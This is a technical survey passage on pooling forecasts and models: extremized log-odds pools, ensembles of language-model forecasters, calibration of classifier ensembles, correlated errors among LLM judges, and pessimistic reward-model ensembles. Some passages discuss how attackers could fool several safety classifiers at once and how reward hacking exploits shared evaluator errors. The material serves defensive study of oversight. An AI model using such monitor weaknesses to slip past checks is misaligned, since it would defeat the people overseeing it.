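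A change in how the detectors' errors are related is harder to correct for. If attackers find a kind of request that fools both detectors, the slope of 2 is too large for those requests, but labels from ordinary traffic will still be consistent with it.

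## Records of human and language-model forecasters

The right correction for a pooled probability depends on how well calibrated the members are and how much their information overlaps. Researchers can measure it for a particular group using questions whose outcomes are known. Crowds of people forecasting geopolitics gained from extremizing, sometimes by a large factor. Pairs of language models have mostly needed little extremizing, and some have needed the opposite.

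### Crowds of people

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, argued for the extremized geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool with its log odds multiplied by a factor. They had forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their model assumes that each expert reports the right log odds divided by a common factor, plus a random error. Averaging cancels much of the random error, and multiplying by the factor undoes the division. The extremized pool had the best Brier score on these events, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median even without extremizing. The best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92, a range wide enough to turn a pooled probability of 0.8 into anything from 0.83 to 0.996.

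Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages of people's forecasts need to be moved closer to 0 or 1. One reason is that people hold partly different information, which makes the average underconfident even when each forecast is calibrated. The other is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so errors in forecasts near either end tend to pull the average toward the middle. Suppose the right probability is 0.95, and two experts err by 2 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale. They report 0.993 and 0.72, which average 0.86. Averaging their log odds instead gives 0.95.

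On public forums, advocates of the geometric mean of odds also argued that it responds more than the plain average to differences between extreme probabilities. If an outsider gives an event a probability of 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%, the plain average is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider gave 0.01% instead, the plain average would fall only to 5.01%, but the geometric mean of odds would give 0.33%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the insider's lower figure reflects real knowledge, and Mennen's objection about merged categories still applies.

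A test on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, supported the advocates. The median question had 78 forecasters.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
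| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the Brier score by 0.014 to 0.016, more than changing the pooling rule from the average to the geometric mean of odds, which lowered it by 0.006 to 0.008. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and made the log loss worse. One suggested explanation is that the Metaculus crowd was underconfident before 2020 and then improved, so a correction that suited the older questions was too strong for later ones.

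The choice between the two means matters less when nobody reports an extreme probability. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two means performed about equally well.

### Pairs of language models

Language models can cheaply supply many forecasts of the same event, but the strongest model may be expensive or unavailable. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models could replace it. They used forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions and scores them once the answers are known.

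Peng and colleagues sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. Half of each group's questions were used for training and half for testing. The benchmark was the model with the lowest Brier score on the test half. The candidates were the 1,121 pairs in which both models scored worse than the benchmark.

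They tested two rules that learn from the training half. For reports p₁ and p₂, the linear rule gives

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with a maximum of 1,

and the log-odds rule gives

log odds of the result = w₁ × (log odds of p₁) + w₂ × (log odds of p₂).

These rules are more flexible than the linear and logarithmic pools because their weights need not sum to one, though they cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues also tested fixed rules, including four designed for worst-case guarantees. The table includes two of those four. Arieli and colleagues' weighted average gives more weight to reports near 0 or 1, and Chen and colleagues' log-odds rule is used here with exponents of 0.56.

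| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Arieli and colleagues' weighted average | 10 of 16 | 4.3% | 58.7% |
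| Chen and colleagues' log-odds rule | 9 of 16 | 3.9% | 54.0% |

The first column of results overstates what an operator could achieve. Peng and colleagues used test scores to find successful pairs, so the column shows that a good pair existed, but an operator would have to identify it in advance. The pair percentages do not depend on choosing the best pair. They may slightly understate how well the pairs perform, because the benchmark is the model that happened to do best on the test questions.

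Among the fixed rules, the plain average matched or beat the benchmark for the largest share of pairs, although the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the benchmark slightly more often (33.5% of pairs against 30.8%). The worst-case rules did no better on these pairs, possibly because the situations they guard against are rare in the data. Learning the weights lowered the linear rule's Brier score for 949 of the 1,121 pairs, and the plain average did at least as well for the other 172.

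These results also fit the theorem that averaging calibrated forecasts spoils their calibration while often improving their accuracy. The average matched or beat both members' Brier scores in 66% of pairs, but matched or beat both on calibration error in only 42%. (Calibration error here is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.)

### Why the learned linear rule did best

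Much of the learned linear rule's success seems to come from its ability to shrink every forecast, so that success is weaker evidence for linear pooling than it looks. In one group of nine models, the best pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. With these weights, two forecasts of 0.9 become 0.61 and two forecasts of 0.1 become 0.07, whereas a linear pool would return 0.9 and 0.1. The pair's Brier score was 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the benchmark and 0.173 for the best pair under the log-odds rule.

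Shrinkage of this kind helps when events happen less often than the models predict. The log-odds rule cannot make the same correction because it has no intercept, so it can only move forecasts towards or away from one half. Adding an intercept, as in Platt scaling, would let it lower every forecast, but Peng and colleagues did not test that version.

For a group of eight models answering finance questions, the benchmark's Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The best log-odds pair scored 0.246 with weights of 0.18 and 0.11, which turn two reports of 0.9 into 0.65. The best linear pair scored 0.201, but it multiplied one model's forecasts by 0.54 and gave the other model no weight, so the whole gain came from rescaling a single model.

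The same pattern appears across the 16 groups. In the nine that include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best linear pair's weights sum to between 0.66 and 0.80, and the pair matched or beat the benchmark in eight. The other seven groups contain only models from 2025 and 2026. Their weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06, close to the sum of 1 that a true linear pool requires, and the best pair matched or beat the benchmark in only three. The mix of questions may have mattered more than the age of the models, because three groups of 2025 models also had weights that summed to about 0.73 when Peng and colleagues required 4,000 shared questions.

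Rescaling also makes the pooled probabilities inconsistent. With weights of 0.45 and 0.23, two reports of 0.5 for an event become 0.34. If the operator asks about the opposite event, the models' reports of 0.5 again become 0.34, so the two probabilities add up to 0.68 rather than 1. The operator therefore has to settle the wording of each question in advance and keep to it.

Peng and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of pooling from that of recalibration. They applied Platt scaling to each weaker model on its own and took the best result in each group. This result matched or beat the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Combining two models therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration. However, they did not recalibrate the benchmark, which was the strongest model, so it is unclear how often a pair would beat a recalibrated version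 of that model.

The sum of the log-odds weights also measures how much extremizing the models needed. A sum above one extremizes the pool, and a sum below one pulls it toward 50%. For the best pairs, the sum was above one in nine groups and below one in seven. It exceeded 1.1 in only two groups, with a maximum of 1.58. The factor of √3, or 1.73, that worked well for Alur and colleagues would have been too large for all 16 pairs.

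### Larger pools and shared errors

Pooling more than two models brought little extra benefit. Under the learned linear rule, at least one pair matched or beat the benchmark in 11 groups, and at least one pool of three did so in 12. Pools of four and pools of five each did so in 11. Most groups have far more possible pools of five than pairs, so chance alone should have favoured the larger pools.

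Shared errors are a likely reason, although Peng and colleagues did not measure them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated predictions on yes/no questions from Metaculus's AI benchmark, so extra forecasts from similar models add little. The strongest ensembles combined models that were accurate but different from one another. xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less correlated with the others'.

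*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. By the formula for the effective number of members, three such models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. The paper gives 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as the number of models grows.

That correlation may overstate how many mistakes the models share. Researchers usually measure a forecast's error against an outcome of 0 or 1. If an event has a true chance of one half and two models both report about 0.5, both errors will be close to 0.5 in the same direction, although neither model made a mistake. The high correlation does mean that averaging cannot lower the Brier score much, but part of the shared error is luck that no forecaster could have predicted.

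In Metaculus's tournaments, a pool of AI forecasting programs, or bots, did worse when it included weaker members. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with ten professional forecasters. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The ten best bots scored −0.26 per question as a team, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which on yes/no questions would mean giving the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did.

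The spring round had shown a similar pattern on 99 questions. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Metaculus had ranked the bots on a separate set of questions, so the small teams did not benefit from hindsight. It pooled each team's forecasts using the median on yes/no questions, rescaled medians on multiple-choice questions and an average of the distributions on numeric ones. A median limits the effect of a few wild forecasts but not of a majority of mediocre ones, which may explain why the largest teams did badly. Metaculus used the same method for all team sizes, so these results do not show whether another method would have done better.

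Many of the spring bots pooled several forecasts before submitting one. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, which generally forecast each question five times and submitted a combined answer. A team's median can therefore pool forecasts that have already been pooled once. Bot makers disagreed about whether extremizing or recalibrating a bot's forecasts helps, so an operator who extremized the median might correct some forecasts twice and others once.

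### What average scores leave out

A pool can score better than its best model without adding new information about the world. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows the models the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested the forecasters that had enough resolved market questions. By August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. On such questions, a pool of several models could improve on each of them just by averaging out the noise they add to the same price. An operator could do as well or better by using the price directly.

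The results also depend on the mix of questions. When Peng and colleagues analysed categories separately, the learned linear rule matched or beat the benchmark for 82% of pairs on finance questions but only 22% on politics. The log-odds rule did so for 11% of pairs on finance and 17% on politics. The benchmarks were much weaker on finance, with Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25 against 0.08 to 0.11 on politics, so rescaling had more to correct. A ranking of rules from one mix of questions may therefore not hold for another.

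All of these questions also came from ordinary events and markets. Nobody searched for questions that the models would get wrong together, as a user might search for inputs that fool several safety classifiers at once, so the scores do not measure how a pool performs under attack.

They provide almost as little information about rare events. Suppose an event has a chance of one in 1,000, and one pool gives it 0.001 while another gives it 0.01. The second pool's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.00008, whereas the 95% intervals around Peng and colleagues' scores typically extend about 0.01 on either side. Even a test of 1,000 independent questions of this kind would have a 37% chance of containing no events. The pool that gave 0.001 would then look better even if its estimates were dangerously low.

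## Experiments with ensembles of classifiers

An engineer who pools classifiers often trains them too, and so has some control over how many errors they share. With large labelled test sets, the engineer can measure how well each pooling rule works and how strongly the classifiers depend on one another.

### Averaging probabilities or logits

A neural classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

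p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network architecture several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed this method, the deep ensemble, in 2017. According to *Classification of Radio Sources Through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), they concluded that averaging the networks' probabilities gives well-calibrated predictions. The 2025 paper used a version that takes less computation, fine-tuning one pretrained network 50 times, each time with a new random final layer. Ensemble members differ more if they learn from different data, have different architectures or start from different base models (large pretrained networks that developers adapt to a task).

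Averaging the members' probabilities gives the linear pool by definition. Averaging their logits gives the logarithmic pool. To see why, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

ln p_k = z_k − ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The last term is the same for every class, so the average of the members' log probabilities is their average logit minus a constant. Rescaling removes the constant and leaves the rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities, with equal weights.

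Averaging probabilities can produce a different label from averaging logits. If three networks assign "harmful" probabilities of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.90, averaging the probabilities gives 0.51, while averaging the logits and converting back to a probability gives 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first method labels the input harmful.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study a family of pools that includes both. For each class they compute

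((p₁^r + … + pₙ^r)/n)^(1/r)

and rescale the results to sum to one. The linear pool has r = 1, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as r approaches 0. They prove that for any r from 0 to 1, the pool's log loss on each case is at most the members' average log loss. For r = 1, this is because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For r = 0, it is because the geometric means add up to at most one, so rescaling can only raise them.

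Outside that range the guarantee fails, and the pool's log loss can exceed its members' average. As r falls towards minus infinity, the pool approaches the lowest probability that any member gives each class, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With two classes, if two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, this pool gives it 0.091. Its log loss is 2.40, while the members' average is 2.36.

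In tests with ensembles of ten networks, neither average was always better. The best r was between 1.2 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object), between 0.6 and 1 on film reviews, and between 0.3 and 0.5 on images of skin lesions, where two thirds of the cases belong to one class. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that averaging logits also did better in a 2023 comparison by Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham when some classes were much rarer than others. This finding matters for safety classifiers because harmful requests are usually rare, but neither study tested safety classifiers.

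Logit averaging also did well when the ensemble members received different inputs. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that each process only one kind of input, such as sound or video, on the CREMA-D dataset. Averaging logits was the most accurate method for every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging raw probabilities was the least accurate, and calibrating the networks first closed part of the gap.

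The theory of independent evidence suggests why the logarithmic pool can choose the best label even when its probabilities are underconfident. If sound and video give independent evidence and all classes are equally common, the correct rule is to add the members' logits. Averaging the logits gives less extreme probabilities than adding them, but it ranks the classes in the same order.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

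Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared calibrating the members of an ensemble with calibrating their average. They used temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, the temperature. To measure calibration error, they grouped cases by the probability given to the most likely class, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers. The table shows their results for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100, with calibration error in percentage points.

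| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of the networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, scaled afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The raw networks were overconfident, so averaging them improved calibration. Once scaling had nearly calibrated each network, averaging made the result badly underconfident, as the theorem on linear pools predicts. The average of the scaled networks still had a much better log loss and Brier score than the single scaled networks, so choosing by calibration error alone would wrongly favor a single network.

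Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that this underconfidence is linked to the gain in accuracy. The ensemble's probability for its chosen class is the mean of the members' probabilities for that class. No member gives that class more than it gives its own first choice, so the ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average. If each member's confidence matches its accuracy overall, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must therefore be underconfident. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, the scaled networks were 70.8% accurate with a calibration error of 2.1 points, so their confidence averaged at most about 73%. Their ensemble was 78.4% accurate, so it was underconfident by at least five points.

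Wu and Gales found smaller differences on CIFAR-100 when they compared temperatures applied before and after averaging. For LeNet, an old and weak network, the calibration error was 11.6 without correction, 3.2 with separate temperatures before averaging and 2.2 with one temperature afterwards. For DenseNet-121, a much stronger network, it was about 1.6 in all three cases. One possible reason is that they tuned the temperatures applied before averaging to calibrate the ensemble rather than each member. Rahaman and Thiery also tried giving all members a single temperature, chosen to calibrate their average. This left the members slightly overconfident and worked about as well as applying a temperature after averaging.

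The order matters more when training data are scarce. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on about 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. They used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. The calibration error was 7.0 for a single network and 13.9 for the average of all 30. Scaling the average with a temperature fitted on only 50 labelled images lowered the error to 3.3.

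With logit averaging, applying a common temperature before pooling gives the same result as applying it afterwards, because dividing every logit by a number also divides their average by that number. Calibrating members first can improve accuracy by putting different kinds of network on a common scale, as in the CREMA-D experiment. But fitting a separate temperature to each member can still leave the pool underconfident, so an operator who calibrates members first should also check the pool afterwards and correct it if necessary.

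### Classifiers that return a set

Some ensembles preserve their members' disagreement as a credal set, a convex set of probability functions. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, build one from an ordinary deep ensemble without retraining it. For each class, they record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The set contains every probability function within these limits. With three or more classes, it can be larger than the convex hull of the members' predictions.

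To choose a label, the wrapper moves the same fraction α of the way up each interval:

p_k = L_k + α(U_k − L_k), where α = (1 − sum of the L_k) / (sum of the U_k − L_k).

This value of α makes the probabilities sum to one. In a weather example from Wang and colleagues, three forecasters give probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for rain; 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for sun; and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2 for cloud. The lowest values sum to 0.4 and the widths of the ranges sum to 1.6, so α is 0.375. The wrapper then gives 0.325 for rain, 0.288 for sun and 0.388 for cloud, compared with 0.333, 0.300 and 0.367 from the plain average.

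For a yes/no event, α is always one half, so the wrapper returns the midpoint of the interval. For the three safety classifiers with reports of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, the midpoint is 0.31, while the average is 0.24. As shown earlier, this midpoint can depend on whether the operator updates before or after pooling.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether the set helps to detect unfamiliar images, meaning those unlike the training data. Entropy measures how evenly a probability function spreads over the classes, and is zero when one class has probability 1. The two standard scores for an ensemble are the entropy of its members' averaged probabilities and the amount by which this exceeds the members' average entropy, which reflects their disagreement. The wrapper replaces these with the highest entropy in the set and the difference between the highest and lowest. The table gives the percentage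 of cases in which each score, using five ResNet-50 networks, ranked a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, where chance is 50%.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Entropy of average | Members' disagreement | Highest entropy in set | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.8 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.8 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
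| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 78.5 | 73.8 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.2 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 66.2 |

The wrapper improved on the matching standard score in every row, by up to 6.4 points. But its best score beat the better standard score for each kind of image by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. The choice of score mattered far more on ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that a standard network had confidently mistaken for familiar objects. There the entropy of the average was no better than chance, while the members' disagreement was still somewhat informative.

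A second method, credal ensembling, takes the convex hull of the members' outputs. It can first discard the outputs furthest from a central one, which could protect the hull from a faulty member. However, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) kept all ten members because earlier work had found that this detects unfamiliar inputs best. One network's differing output may be the only sign that an input is unusual, so discarding outliers to protect decisions can make detection worse.

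In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that networks with different random seeds disagree mainly because of chance in training. Their method, CreDRO, instead trains each member to handle a different degree of change in the data between training and use. Each member learns from the fraction of each batch on which its loss is highest. By default, these fractions range from 0.5 to 1, so five members use 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. They report that CreDRO consistently detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary deep ensembles and earlier credal methods. This suggests that how engineers train the members matters, as well as how they score the disagreement.

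Running several networks takes a lot of computation, so *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's intervals. This network matched or beat the original ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs and took much less computation to run. In the credal deep ensembles described in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), each member already outputs an interval for every class, so the final set also reflects uncertainty within each member.

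In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many of these approaches on ImageNet. In one task, classifiers could decline to answer the inputs they were least sure about. A single network was hard to beat, and the methods that did beat it included some that use credal sets and some that use ordinary distributions. Hofman and colleagues conclude that how a method builds its ensemble matters more for this task than how it represents uncertainty. On images very unlike the training data, a plain deep ensemble and a credal method were both among the best.

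If every member confidently gives the same wrong answer, the set shrinks almost to a point, and no measure of its width will reveal the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for models that score answers. An operator cannot tell from the members' scores alone how large their shared error is, and so needs some outside measure of quality.

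### Mistakes that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that shared correct answers would not inflate the result. On some benchmarks, the models agreed about 60% of the time, whereas two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

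In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) strengthens this trend. If developers use one model to check another, the checker may therefore miss the first model's mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied panels of language models that vote on an answer. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of members.

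The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, although an operator would need labels to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between judges to 0.46 and lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.94.

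Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since many items also divided the human annotators. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the dependence, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

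A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel did better than any of its members.

### When every member is wrong

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and each pair misses 1% together, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The share of harmful requests that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and would be 0.1% if the classifiers were fully independent.

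*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured failures of this kind for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted just over 2%. Because the count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Errors in the answer key would also look like failures of every model.

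A vote, or a router that sends each question to one model, can only return an answer that some model in the ensemble gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. On the mathematics problems, this limit was 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%.

Chen's limit does not apply to every pool of probabilities, because an average can rank first a class that no single classifier ranks first. For example, if one classifier gives three classes probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which ranks the second class first. For a single yes/no label, however, if every classifier gives a harmful request a probability of harm below 0.5, so does any linear or logarithmic pool of them. A blocking threshold below 0.5 could still catch the request.

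### Diversity and the choice of test

Adding different models can make a vote worse if some of them are weak. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On a hard test, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. On an easier mix of tests, the loss was 2 points. But among models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model.

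Wu and Gales gained only a little accuracy by combining different architectures. On CIFAR-100, their best single design, an ensemble of ten networks, was 83.5% accurate, and weighted mixtures of designs reached at most 83.9%. Although they had calibrated each design's ensemble first, the mixture was again slightly underconfident.

Choosing models from different developers does not reliably give independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, the difference between families was small, and the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. An operator therefore has to measure shared errors on the task itself.

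Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures because some models will guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so shared grading errors may account for some of these failures.

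A yes/no label leaves even more room for lucky guesses. If eight classifiers had no information about a new kind of attack and each guessed independently with even odds, all eight would miss a given attack only 0.4% of the time. If they had all learned to label unfamiliar requests harmless, they would miss it every time. The operator can find out which case applies only by running a test that includes attacks of this kind.

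## Ensembles of reward models: derivations and experiments

A reward model scores each answer to a prompt with a number, the reward. Developers combine several reward models into an ensemble in the hope that if one scores an answer too high, the rest will not. Training a language model on the ensemble's scores is also a search for answers that the ensemble scores wrongly, even if no one intends it.

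### Rewards as log odds

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links the rewards r(A) and r(B) of two answers to a probability:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The difference between the rewards is therefore the log odds that A wins. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 to 0.88.

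If J reward models score both answers, the difference between the average rewards is

[(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + (r_J(A) − r_J(B))] / J,

which is the average of the members' log odds. Averaging rewards is thus the equal-weight logarithmic pool of the members' win probabilities. Averaging the win probabilities themselves is the linear pool.

The two averages can favour different answers. Suppose two models score A 2 below B, and a third scores A 5 above B. A's average lead is 0.33, so the logarithmic pool gives A a 0.58 chance of winning. The models' individual probabilities that A wins are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.99, which average to 0.41, so the linear pool favours B. One model with an extreme reward can outweigh two others when a developer averages rewards, but it has much less influence on an average of probabilities.

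However, averaging win probabilities may leave no best answer. Suppose three models give answers A, B and C rewards of (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). The average win probability is 0.66 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Average rewards cannot form such a cycle, because they place all answers on one scale. In this example, all three answers tie with an average reward of 5.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) limits the influence of very high rewards in another way. It subtracts the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, converts the difference to a win probability and takes the logarithm. In the example with leads of −2, −2 and 5, if B is the reference answer, raising the third lead to 50 increases the average lead from 0.33 to 15.3 but the average transformed value by only 0.002. The transformation does not limit very low rewards,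 so one model can still make an answer's average very low.

### The arbitrary zero point

Adding a constant to a model's rewards for all answers to a prompt does not change its win probabilities. Training on pairs therefore does not determine the zero point of each model's scale, which can vary from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that this makes the median and minimum of several models' rewards meaningless.

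Suppose model 1 gives answers A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and model 2 gives them 2 and 3. The table shows what happens under three pooling rules when model 1's zero point moves by 5, so that its rewards become 8 and 6.

| Rule | A and B before the shift | A and B after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 and 2 | 5 and 4.5 |
| Minimum | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Mean minus variance | 2.25 and 1 | −4 and 2.25 |

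The mean ranks A first both times, because the shift raises both averages equally. The other two rules switch from A to B, although the difference between the rewards for A and B has not changed in either model.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards, which pushes each pair's average towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single answers, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.

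*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also gives the members a common zero point before taking a minimum. Several language models are trained directly on separate parts of the preference data. Each member's reward for an answer is the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for that answer and the original model's, minus the member's average reward for the same prompt. For models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, this method did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation, which trains a single model directly on preference data. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the common zero point.

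### The mean, the minimum and the rules between them

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of pooling rewards r₁, …, r_J:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest reward from any member;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the rewards, where the developer chooses λ.

The last two are pessimistic, because they lower an answer's reward when the members disagree about it. The worst case is also the lower end of the convex hull of the members' rewards.

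Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived one formula that joins all three. Imagine an adversary who may replace the members' equal weights with any weights q₁, …, q_J that sum to one. The adversary wants a low weighted average but pays a cost for unequal weights, and so minimises

q₁r₁ + … + q_J r_J + b · [q₁ ln(J q₁) + … + q_J ln(J q_J)].

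The best choice makes each weight proportional to e^(−r/b), so low rewards get more weight. Substituting these weights gives the pooled reward

−b log E[exp(−r/b)],

where E is the plain average over the members. If b is very large, unequal weights cost too much and the result is the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest reward, which gives the worst case.

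Suppose three members assign rewards of 1, 2 and 6 to an answer, and b is 1. The adversary's weights are then 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The weighted average of the rewards is 1.29 and the penalty on the weights is 0.49, so the pooled reward is 1.29 + 0.49 = 1.78. This is between the minimum reward, 1, and the mean, 3.

The variance penalty comes from approximating this formula. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. For other distributions, these are only the first two terms of a longer series. The variance of 1, 2 and 6 is 4.67, so with b = 1 the approximation gives 3 − 2.33 = 0.67, which is below every member's reward.

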